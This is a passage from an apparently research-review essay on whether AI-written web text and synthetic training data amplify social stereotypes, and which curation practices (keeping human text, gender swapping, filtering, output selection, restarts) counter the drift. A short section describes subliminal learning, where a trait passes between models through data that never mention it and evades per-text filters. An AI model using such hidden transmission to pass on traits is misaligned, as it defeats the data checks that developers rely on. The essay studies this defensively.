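| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages | August 2026 | 24% |
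| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages | August 2026 | 33% |
| He, Govindan and colleagues | English sites with mostly AI text | January–July 2026 | At least 21% |

New pages have a higher AI share than the whole web because many existing pages predate chatbots. This difference does not explain why two studies of all English pages, from crawls a month apart, found AI shares of 10% and 33%.

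Part of the difference comes from the correction for errors. Visokay and colleagues assumed that nearly all the pages flagged in crawls from before 2022 were false positives. They then used collections of known AI texts to estimate how many such texts the detectors miss. In its simplest form, the correction is

AI share = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

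The open detector wrongly flagged 4.5% of the early English-only pages and caught about 72.5% of the fully AI-written English texts in the tests. If it flagged 27% of pages, the AI-written share corrected for these error rates would be 33%.

The same correction cannot explain the difference from Pew's figure. Pew's version of the detector flagged only about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, so it would have to miss about 70% of AI-written pages for the true share to be 33%. Its threshold may have been stricter, and the two teams also analysed different text. Visokay and colleagues extracted each page's main text and excluded the 42% of captures that had too little of it, while Pew used the whole body text. Pew also ran 62,370 pages through Pangram's commercial detector and got broadly similar totals. It is therefore plausible that between a tenth and a third of all English pages are AI-written.

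The 17% estimate for other languages is less certain because the open detector detected only 36% of the AI texts in the non-English test, which did not include French, Spanish or Japanese.

Visokay and colleagues found that the AI-written share of all web pages rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. But Graphite found that the share among new articles had stayed near 50% since early 2025. Both can be true, because the share among all pages keeps rising when about half of the new pages are AI-written. Faster growth in AI text does not mean that stereotypes in it are growing faster.

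AI text is most common on sites that few other sites link to, such as those of small businesses and local organisations. Visokay and colleagues estimate that it appears on 27.5% of pages in the least connected group of domains and 11.6% in the most connected. The share is 29.5% on .com addresses and about 6% on .edu and .gov addresses. So a model is more likely to have written the staff biographies of a small private clinic than those of a university hospital.

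Most of these counts include human text that a model only edited. Editing rarely changes whom a text describes, so those counts overstate the share of text in which a model chose whom to describe. He, Govindan and colleagues tried to exclude edited text. Their classifier mislabelled only about 0.1% of human-written sites, but it relies on an open detector that misses text from the newest models, so they treat their figure as a lower bound.

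### Whether viewpoints have narrowed

Dolezal and colleagues also tested whether AI text reduces the range of ideas and viewpoints online, using embeddings to compare the meanings of pairs of pages. The average similarity was 0.070 among AI-written or AI-assisted pages, 33% higher than the 0.053 among other pages. Pages also tended to be more similar to each other in months with more AI text (a correlation of 0.47).

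This is weak evidence about viewpoints. Two pages on the same subject can have similar embeddings even if they disagree, so an increase in AI-written product pages could produce the result without any opinion disappearing. Both averages are also close to zero, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Because the AI share rose over the period, anything else that changed steadily over those months would also correlate with it.

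The difference in tone was larger. AI-written pages had an average positive-sentiment score of 0.70, compared with 0.34 for the rest. The researchers found no significant link between the amount of AI text and factual errors or uniformity of style. None of these web studies measured social stereotypes, so they cannot show whether online text now associates nursing with women more strongly than it did in 2022.

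### From web pages to training data

AI-written text remains in training data even though developers discard most of what they crawl. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) examined two curated training collections, FineWeb-Edu and Nemotron-CC, excluding the text that Nemotron's developers had generated on purpose. A detector's estimate of the probability of AI writing was flat until ChatGPT's release and then rose sharply. The frequency of phrases typical of chatbots, such as "rich tapestry", followed the same pattern.

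The usual filters do not check for AI writing. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) states that most of that model's pretraining text came from Common Crawl, and that simple rules removed 76% of the pool. The rules target features such as banned words in web addresses and leftover shop menus, which a fluent chatbot biography would not contain.

Some later filters could even favour model-written text. Many developers score the quality of each page with a classifier trained on examples of good text. According to *Gaperon* (2025), the classifier that filtered the data for OLMo 2 used synthetic instructions and popular posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations as its examples of good text. *GneissWeb* (2025) used the same classifier and added another, trained on synthetic text and on pages that a language model had rated as educational. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*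 (2026) found that rephrasing a page in the style of Wikipedia can raise its score enough to pass such a filter.

Such a filter lets one model influence the next even when all the selected pages are human-written. If the rating model scored conventional descriptions of nurses as more educational, the new training set would contain more of those descriptions. Stereotypes could pass between models this way, but these works did not test it.

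A rough calculation suggests how much accidental contamination could change an association in one round. Suppose that human-written biographies match the US census, with women as 88% of nurses, and that models write "she" for 98% of nurses, the lowest figure Menz and colleagues found. If models wrote a tenth of the biographies in a training set, the share of women among nurses would rise to 89%, and the odds that a nurse is female would be 1.1 times the original odds. If they wrote a third, the share would rise to about 91%, and the odds would be 1.4 times the original. Training collections also include crawls from before 2022, which would reduce the effect, while a quality filter that favours model-written text would increase it.

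### Synthetic text that developers use on purpose

Developers also add synthetic text deliberately. As *RePro* (2025) explains, they expect to run short of good human text, yet their filters discard much of what they collect. One solution is to have a model rephrase web pages and train on the results. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) compares different prompts, source texts and generator models for doing this. One prompt turns pages into tutorials, and a single configuration produced over 10 million documents.

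Developers use model output more directly after pretraining. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* notes that they increasingly train on synthetic example answers, and that earlier models also write the candidate answers for preference training or choose between them. The model writing the answers can be a stronger one from another developer. For example, Qwen3-32B wrote answers in the OLMo 3 preference data that Blank and colleagues studied.

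Developers have much less control over accidental contamination. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (2026) points out that nobody can be certain who wrote a given text, which makes filtering by origin difficult.

| | Typical laboratory loop | Accidental contamination | Deliberate use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer | The previous model | Many models, often unidentified | A model the developer chose |
| Selection | Little or none | General web filters | Chosen prompts, sources and filters |
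| Human text | Often none, or only prompts | A large part of the data | Mixed in, or rephrased |
| Amount of synthetic text | Known | Uncertain | Known |

Deliberate use does not necessarily limit stereotypes, because developers select for other qualities. In the 2026 comparison of rephrasing methods, a check for leaked benchmark answers found matches in at most 0.057% of the generated documents. Such a check would not detect a change in how often nurses are called "she". The type of generation probably matters more than whether the use is deliberate, because rephrasing usually keeps the people in the source text, whereas generating a new story includes generating its characters.

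The web also differs from the laboratory in the number of models involved. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) argues that thousands of models draw on shared text collections and add their own output to them, so contamination between models is normal. Biases that differ between models could partly cancel out, but a stereotype that most models share would not. Dolezal and colleagues call it an open question whether the damage seen when a model trains on its own output also occurs when many models train on each other's.

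### Why a trend across releases would prove little

Researchers could look for amplification in practice by giving the same stereotype test to successive releases of one model family. Existing results are hard to combine into such a series because the tests differ, even between the studies of OLMo 7B and OLMo 3.

Even a consistent trend on a single test would not show that recursive training had caused it, since developers change several things at once between releases. Post-training alone can outweigh the likely effect of contamination. In the OLMo 3 models that Gadhia and colleagues studied, post-training roughly tripled the odds of a worker being female, whereas the rough calculation for nurses suggested that contamination would multiply the odds by only 1.1 to 1.4. Those figures measure different things, but a new post-training method could easily hide a change that came from web text,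 or be mistaken for one. Model size can matter too, as it did in the salary tests by Li and colleagues.

Web text has also changed for reasons unrelated to AI. Thomas and colleagues found that its length, wording and mix of subjects had been shifting since 2013, long before chatbots. Some of the sharpest changes came in 2017, when Common Crawl began to cover more sites. If newer text associates nursing more strongly with women, the cause could be AI writing, a different selection of websites, or a change in what people write.

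Thomas and colleagues avoided some of these complications by training a separate 411-million-parameter model from scratch on each year of web text, so size and post-training did not vary. However, they measured only how well each model predicted text from other years. Testing such models for stereotypes would still not separate the effect of AI text from the effects of other changes in the web. None of these studies isolates the effect of recursive training on stereotypes in a released model.

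### People who learn a bias from AI

In practice, the feedback loop also includes people. Wang and colleagues simulated users who stop using a model that serves them badly, but users who stay may change their own judgements. *How human-AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) tested this in experiments with 1,401 participants. People who interacted with biased AI systems became more biased, and significantly more so than people who interacted with other people.

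The researchers attribute the difference partly to AI systems' tendency to exaggerate biases and partly to how people see AI. The Debrief, a news site, reports that the AI influenced participants less when the researchers told them its decisions came from another person. Many participants did not realise how much the AI had affected them. Interacting with an accurate AI, however, improved people's judgements.

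Glickman and Sharot describe a snowball effect in which small errors of judgement become much larger. Their result concerns the people who used the AI and does not establish that those people then pass the bias on to others. Participants in the transmission chains of Kashima and of Dallimore and colleagues did pass on stereotypes, which makes this plausible, but those participants had not learned the stereotypes from an AI.

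If users write what they have absorbed from chatbots, human-written text on the web will drift as well. Retraining experiments that add human text each round normally take it from a fixed collection, so they leave out this effect. A detector of AI-generated text would also miss it, because it would correctly classify the text as human-written.

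## Which data curation practices counter the drift

A developer can counter the drift by keeping human text in the training data, balancing or filtering what models write, selecting among their outputs, or restarting each generation from the same model. The evidence is strongest for keeping human text. It pulls each new model back towards the human text, so the result depends on how much of that text remains and what it contains.

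### How much human text to keep

In much of the early research on model collapse, each model's outputs replaced the previous training data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that in practice new data tend to be added to the old, and that this prevents collapse.

A short calculation shows why accumulation protects against chance losses. If all batches are the same size, the batch added in round n makes up 1/(n + 1) of the data, so a sampling accident in that batch moves the overall share by only 1/(n + 1) as much. However many rounds follow, the total variance stays below

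(1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …) ≈ 0.64

times the variance of one batch. In the earlier example of chance drift, each round had 50 texts about nurses, and 90% of the nurses were women at the start. With accumulation, the standard deviation across loops would never exceed about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 12.8 points after ten rounds of replacement.

Sharpening is harder to stop because it pushes every batch in the same direction. In the earlier example, each round of generation multiplied the log-odds by 1.25, so a share of 60% rose to 98% in ten rounds of replacement. If the 60% is the share of women among teachers in human text, accumulation would limit the rise to 69% in the tenth synthetic batch, but the share would keep rising slowly as human text became a smaller part of the data.

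Preservation can stop the growth, because the proportion of human text stays fixed. If h is that proportion, the share of women in the training data settles at the value p for which

p = h × 0.60 + (1 − h) × S(p)

where S(p) is the share that a model writes after training on data with share p. The table gives the final percentages of women among teachers.

| Human text in each round | Women in training data | Women in model output |
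|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60 | 62 |
| 50% | 63 | 66 |
| 25% | 74 | 79 |
| 10% | 92 | 95 |
| None | 100 | 100 |

The drift nearly stops when half of the training data is human text, but only slows when a tenth is. With a tenth, the level in the training data reaches about 85% after ten rounds and 92% in the end, so a short experiment would underestimate the final level.

The amount of human text also determines whether small accidents can grow. Suppose that the human text describes equal numbers of female and male teachers. Near an even split, generation multiplies a small imbalance by 1.25, and mixing in human text multiplies it by 1 − h. The imbalance shrinks if

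1.25 × (1 − h) < 1

which requires more than 20% human text. With only 10%, an even split is unstable, and the share of women drifts to about 88% or 12%, depending on which gender happens to gain an early lead.

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, found the same contrast in a loop where simulated users pick their favourite outputs and gradually come to prefer what the model shows them. In their main test, the simulated users chose from 10,000 pictures that an image generator produced each round. Without photographs from the original dataset in the training data, an initial preference for aeroplanes raised their share of the pictures from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds, and with an initial preference for cats, cats took over. When original photographs made up 90% of the training data, all ten classes stayed near 10%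 with either initial preference.

They also proved that the loop has a single end point if the synthetic share is small enough, but the bound is extremely conservative. Even for users who choose almost at random, the theorem requires more than five-sixths human data. For the strong preferences in the experiment, it allows about one synthetic example in ten billion. The successful test used 10% synthetic data, far more than the theorem covers.

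Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, proved that two models training on each other's output also stabilize if both receive enough human data. Above that threshold, their distance from the result of purely human training grows at most in proportion to the synthetic share of the data. The proof assumes that each model's training error has a single lowest point, which is not true of large neural networks. Neither theorem gives a percentage of human text that language model developers could rely on.

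### What the human text contains

Training on human text moves a model towards the balance in that text, whether or not that balance is desirable. The GPT-2 experiments on political slant in *Bias Amplification* show this clearly because they started from a balanced set of human articles. The right-leaning share of the output ended at 41.9% when a random 10% of those articles was added in each round, and at 42.7% with accumulation. Without any countermeasure, it peaked at 67.6%. Both final figures are below the starting level and closer to the one-third share in the human articles. By the tenth round, human articles also made up only about a tenth of the accumulated data, which may explain why the two results are similar.

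In the test that started from only centrist articles, preservation kept the text from collapsing, but the centrist share of the output still rose to 88.2%. *Bias Amplification* presents this as evidence that preservation does not necessarily stop bias from growing. However, every preserved article was centrist, so preservation pulled the output towards 100%. The share rose above the first model's level but stayed below the level in the human text. Similarly, a fixed collection of biographies in which 88% of nurses are women would tend to keep a model near 88%, and would raise the share in a model that started lower.

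The researchers suggest giving more weight to underrepresented categories when choosing which human articles to keep. They warn that this would add sampling error and could bring back collapse, but they did not test the approach.

Accumulation worked less well in Wang and colleagues' political experiments. It slowed the growth in right-leaning slant but did not bring the score down towards an even split. With Llama 2 7B and continued training, it made the text more coherent but did not reduce the slant. But in their test of preferences for creative and non-creative writing, accumulation kept the model close to the result for human data.

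The starting data may explain part of the disagreement with the GPT-2 study. Wang's team began with human text that leaned right by 60% to 40%, so keeping that text in the training data would not pull a model back to an even split. Their team also added new prompts in each round and generated training text by sampling, whereas the GPT-2 study reused its prompts and always used the most likely word. No experiment has varied these conditions one at a time.

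#### Choosing human text to protect a minority

If the content of the human text matters, a developer can get more out of a small amount by choosing it deliberately. Wei and colleagues worked out how to do this for a category that should keep at least a share θ. If the synthetic text might contain none of that category, the human text has to supply all of it:

share needed in human text = θ / proportion of human text

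The goal was for frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to keep at least 8% of the generated pictures, although the simulated users initially preferred aeroplanes. Only a third of the data was human, so each of the four classes had to make up about 24% of the human data, leaving little room for other classes. After 20 rounds, the four classes had shares between 8.4% and 11.3%. With an evenly balanced human set, their shares were between 5.9% and 7.7%, below the target, even when human data made up half the total.

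To guarantee that men remain 12% of the nurse examples, a developer would need 24% men in the human text if half the data is human. If only a tenth is human, the guarantee is impossible because the human text would have to be 120% men. The formula guarantees only the share of men in the training data, and a model could still generate a smaller share than it was trained on. The image experiment also used classes that are easy to count and a classifier that identified them with at least 93% accuracy. A stereotype in the adjectives used for male and female nurses would be much harder to specify.

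### Swapping genders and filtering stereotypes

Gender swapping changes the synthetic data itself. For each gendered text, the developer adds a version about the other gender, so a text about a female nurse is joined by one about a male nurse. Kattamuri and colleagues tested this in their chains with Gemma, comparing it with a filter that removed strongly stereotyped instructions and a control that added neutral instructions to match the size of the swapped set.

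The table gives their classifier-based score, the gap between the predicted probabilities for male and female. Lower scores are meant to indicate less bias.

| Method | Low starting bias | Medium | High | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.424 | 0.140 | 0.057 | 0.207 |
| Gender swapping | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.039 | 0.018 |
| Filtering | 0.241 | 0.278 | 0.057 | 0.192 |
| Added neutral text | 0.424 | 0.124 | 0.108 | 0.219 |

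Swapping reduced the average score by 91%, with most of the reduction coming from texts with low starting bias. The score fell by 99% for those texts, 94% for texts with medium bias and only 32% for texts with high bias.

The score is a poor measure of stereotypes, though. If the researchers averaged the predicted probabilities over all texts, a standard logistic classifier would return almost exactly the proportions of male and female texts in its training data. The score would then measure only whether the two are equally common, which swapping guarantees. A collection with 100 female nurses and 100 male engineers would get a perfect score. This could also explain why, without any intervention, the texts that started with the most bias had the lowest score.

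The score is also unstable. In the control, adding neutral text nearly doubled it at high bias, from 0.057 to 0.108, so the fall to 0.039 with swapping is too small to mean much. On the embedding measure, swapping gave higher bias than no intervention, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.80). Kattamuri's team argue that the paired texts form two clearly separate clusters, which this measure counts as bias even when both genders appear in every job.

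The case for swapping therefore rests more on how it works than on these scores. If every female nurse has a male counterpart, the training data contain no link between nursing and gender. The experiment did not include training a language model on the swapped texts, so it is unclear how much of the link such a model would still reproduce from its earlier training.

Developers would probably also have to repeat the swap in every round. In the sharpening example, if a single swap leaves women at 51% instead of 50%, ten more rounds of replacement raise their share to 59%. A full swap targets equal numbers of women and men, although most real nurses are women. A developer who wants text to reflect the workforce would have to swap only some of the biographies.

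Filtering had inconsistent effects even on the same score, which fell by 43% at low bias, doubled at medium bias and did not change at high bias. Kattamuri's team suggest that the filter removed useful text along with the stereotypes and made the data less varied. The score is too weak for these results to show that filtering causes harm, but they offer little reason to rely on it.

In *Bias Amplification*, Li and colleagues, who studied salaries and hiring, also tried three ways to limit bias from synthetic text: labelling biased text, removing words that reveal identity, and penalising the model for departing from human data. The effects varied, and the tests covered only one round of training.

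### Why a filter can miss a trait

Removing explicit stereotypes still leaves indirect signs of gender. A filter that looks for "she" near "nurse" would miss biographies in which female nurses are "caring" and male nurses are "skilled". In Chen and colleagues' image captions, for example, a classifier could often guess a person's gender after the researchers had removed all the gendered words.

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) showed that a belief can also pass from one model to another when the training data never mention it, as *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* explains. For example, Vo and colleagues followed a preference for owls through sequences of numbers.

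One possible explanation is that a trait changes a model's weights, which affect everything the model writes. A preference for owls could slightly change which numbers the model is likely to write. A new model that learns to match those numbers may move its own weights in the same direction. A filter examines each text separately, so it cannot detect a pattern of tiny differences in probability across thousands of harmless texts.

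If stereotypes behave like the owl preference, a developer could remove every stereotyped sentence from a model's output and still pass on part of the stereotype. None of these studies tested this. The models in the owl experiment were also copies of the same original, while much of the synthetic text on the web comes from other developers' models. The result is therefore more relevant to a company that trains a model on the output of its own earlier model than to accidental contamination from the web.

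Developers therefore have to test the trained model as well as inspect its training data. Adding human text still helps, because it dilutes hidden signals without anyone having to find them.

### Choosing among a model's outputs

Instead of removing bad texts, a developer can have a model write several versions and keep the best. Wang and colleagues generated at least four continuations of each news article and scored each one:

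score = fluency + 3 × similarity

The fluency score came from a detector of incoherent text. The similarity score was +1 if the continuation was close enough in meaning to what the journalist wrote, and −1 otherwise. The method also generated more candidate continuations for the underrepresented, left-leaning articles and took more of its training data from them.

In tests with Qwen2.5-1.5B, this selection method limited political slant better than accumulation and three simpler ways of selecting texts, under both restarts and continued training. For the preference between creative and non-creative writing, it came second to accumulation. The researchers tested only one small model and present these comparisons in charts without listing the values.

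The method needs a human-written continuation for every prompt, and a developer who has those could simply train on them. In the same study, human continuations led to much less slant than synthetic ones. Selection would be more useful if it worked with only a small set of human examples, or with general rules. The scoring system allows additional rules, but the researchers did not test one for stereotypes.

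Wyllie and colleagues proposed selecting training data based on algorithmic reparation, the idea that machine learning should actively correct disadvantages instead of treating existing data as neutral. Models learn from small batches of examples, adjusting their weights after each batch. In simulations, the researchers chose each batch to represent the groups in the population, and this reduced the unfairness caused by earlier models.

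This kind of selection can only use examples that still exist. Once men had disappeared from the generated faces in one chain, no choice of batches could have brought them back. A developer would have to start selecting early or keep a supply of human data. Representative batches can also still contain stereotypes, for example by including the right number of male nurses but describing them all in stereotyped ways.

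### When several models share a loop

According to Zhang and colleagues, Ferbach and colleagues (2024) proved that a single model trained repeatedly on the outputs people choose moves towards those with the highest reward, which are the ones people prefer. This selection would counter a stereotype if people tended to reject it, and strengthen it if they liked it.

When a second model joins the loop, more selection can have the opposite of its intended effect. Zhang's team illustrate this with a text model and an image model that learn from each other. The following version uses milder feedback, because with the numbers in the paper the two models would swing ever more widely instead of settling. Suppose that people want to raise a quality x, and that the texts they choose also score lower on another quality, y. In each cycle, the selection adds 1 to x and subtracts 1 from y, and the second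 model feeds both qualities back:

new x = −(1/7)x + (3/7)y + 1

new y = (3/7)x + (5/7)y − 1

Starting from zero, x rises at first, so a developer who checked only the first cycle would conclude that the selection was working. But y keeps falling, and the second model carries that fall over to x. The loop settles at x = −1 and y = −5, so the selection has lowered the quality that people wanted to raise.

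Zhang and colleagues also tested two image generators whose simulated users had opposite tastes, one for warm colours and the other for cool ones. They added 2,000 selected pictures per round to the warm model's training data. This made its output warmer when no more than 30% of its synthetic pictures came from the cool model, but less warm when the share was larger. At larger shares, some of the selected pictures reflected the taste of the cool model's users, so the result shows the effect of conflicting selection more than a failure of selection in general. The addition also reduced the share of human pictures from 50% to 40%, which may have contributed.

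A small test with text did not show the same reversal. Two copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, one for summarising long articles and one for paraphrasing short texts, trained only on each other's data. Their scores on their own tasks barely changed, probably because each learned from inputs unlike those in its own test. None of these experiments measured stereotypes, but the theory is a reason for developers to check the effect of selection over several rounds, not only on the next model.

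#### Drawing on several source models

Another suggestion is to use synthetic text from several models, so that no single model's habits dominate. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) tested this in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 models of 8 and 70 billion parameters on answers from Llama alone, from four different models, or from people. They then measured the perplexity of the fine-tuned models' answers under the original Llama. Low perplexity means that the answers stay close to what the original would have written.

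| Source of training answers | Perplexity, 8B model | Perplexity, 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama only | 1.26 | 1.15 |
| Four models | 1.38 | 1.26 |
| People | 2.68 | 2.41 |
| No fine-tuning | 1.30 | 1.20 |

The figures are for answers from source models similar in size to the one being trained. Using four sources prevented the narrowing that occurred with one, but closed only about 9% of the gap between Llama's answers and human ones. The models trained on several sources were also better at predicting human text. However, the single source was always a Llama model, so the benefit may come from using text from models other than Llama rather than from the number of sources.

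The study covered one round and did not measure stereotypes. Whether mixing texts from several models would reduce stereotypes depends on how much the models differ. The chatbots that Menz and colleagues tested differed widely in the gender they gave surgeons, so mixing their texts would average out some of the differences. All of them wrote "she" for nearly every nurse, so mixing could not correct that stereotype.

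The differences between models may also shrink over time. Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, analysed networks of models that train on one another's output. They proved that once such a network has settled, the exchange of synthetic data limits how different its models can be. Mixing several sources might therefore help less after many rounds. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, political slant rose in the first round even when text from a second model was added.

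### Finding the model-written text

Keeping human text in the training data requires identifying it. Provenance records, which document where a text came from and whether a model wrote it, would identify it directly if writers and platforms supplied them. The date a crawler first saved a page is a crude substitute, since little text from before late 2022 comes from chatbots. However, a collection restricted to that period would lack newer knowledge and preserve the stereotypes of its time.

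For newer text without records, developers depend on detectors. The open detector that Visokay and colleagues used caught about 72.5% of fully AI-written English texts and wrongly flagged about 4.5% of older pages. Suppose that a third of a collection is AI-written and a developer removes everything that this detector flags. The remaining AI share is

(0.333 × 0.275) / (0.333 × 0.275 + 0.667 × 0.955) ≈ 0.13

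The filter reduces the share of AI text from a third to about an eighth. In the sharpening example, this would lower the final share of women among teachers in the training data from 61% to 60%. The gain is small because the unfiltered data is already two-thirds human text, which prevents most of the drift. Detection would matter more in a collection made up mostly of model-written text, or if models exaggerate stereotypes more than in this example.

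Both practices could become harder to apply. Wei, Zhang and Zhang note that synthetic content is getting harder to distinguish from human data. A detector that wrongly flags some groups' writing more often than others' would also change whose writing remains in the training data.

In the retraining experiments on gender and political slant, the researchers always knew whether a person or a model had written each text. The experiments therefore show the effect human text can have once a developer has identified it, but they do not test detection or provenance records.

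### Restarts and changes to training

Restarting each generation from the same model prevents changes in the weights from adding up. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* provides the clearest evidence. In its preference training experiments, implanted traits grew reliably under continued training but almost never under restarts. The paper recommends limiting how many rounds of preference training build on one another. It also suggests alternating this training with a fixed, curated set of examples, but does not test this.

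Restarts are less certain to help with stereotypes. The gender gap that Proskurina and colleagues measured and the political slant that Wang and colleagues measured grew even with restarts. Wang and colleagues also point out that restarts can be impractical, because a company may no longer have the right to use its original training data, and a restart could then lose what later versions had learned.

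Sampling text at a temperature of 1 avoids sharpening, and Taori and Hashimoto found less drift with sampling than with beam search. But sampling at this temperature is not enough, because political slant still grew when Wang's team used it.

Overtraining reduced drift in one of Taori and Hashimoto's tests but was less successful in *Bias Amplification*. When GPT-2 was trained for 25 passes through the data instead of five, its right-leaning share grew less in the early rounds, but the method failed to limit it in later rounds, and the text deteriorated more than it did with five passes.

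| Practice | Evidence | Untested conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Preserving human text | Reduced slant in GPT-2 when the human text was balanced; kept image classes balanced at 90% human data | How much current language models need to keep stereotypes stable |
| Accumulating all data | Reduced slant in GPT-2; only slowed it, or had no effect, in Wang and colleagues | Gender stereotypes over many rounds |
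| Choosing human text to protect minorities | Kept four image classes above 8% with one-third human data | Stereotypes in wording, where categories are hard to define |
| Gender swapping | Large fall in a weak score in Kattamuri and colleagues | Retraining on the swapped text |
| Filtering stereotypes | Inconsistent results on the same score | Whether stereotypes pass through filtered text, as the owl preference did |
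| Selecting outputs by score | Least slant of five methods for one small model | Selection without a human version of each text |
| Representative batches | Reduced unfairness in simulations by Wyllie and colleagues | Text, and groups that have already disappeared |
| Selection by people | Steers one model; can backfire when two image models share data | Real users and stereotypes in shared loops |
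| Several source models | Slightly less narrowing after one round in Schaffelder and Gatt | Repeated rounds, and stereotypes that all sources share |
| Provenance records and detection | Detectors find many AI texts, but not all | Whether removing those texts reduces stereotypes in the next model |
| Restarts | Stopped nearly all growth of implanted traits in preference training | Preference training that rewards a stereotype already in the starting model |
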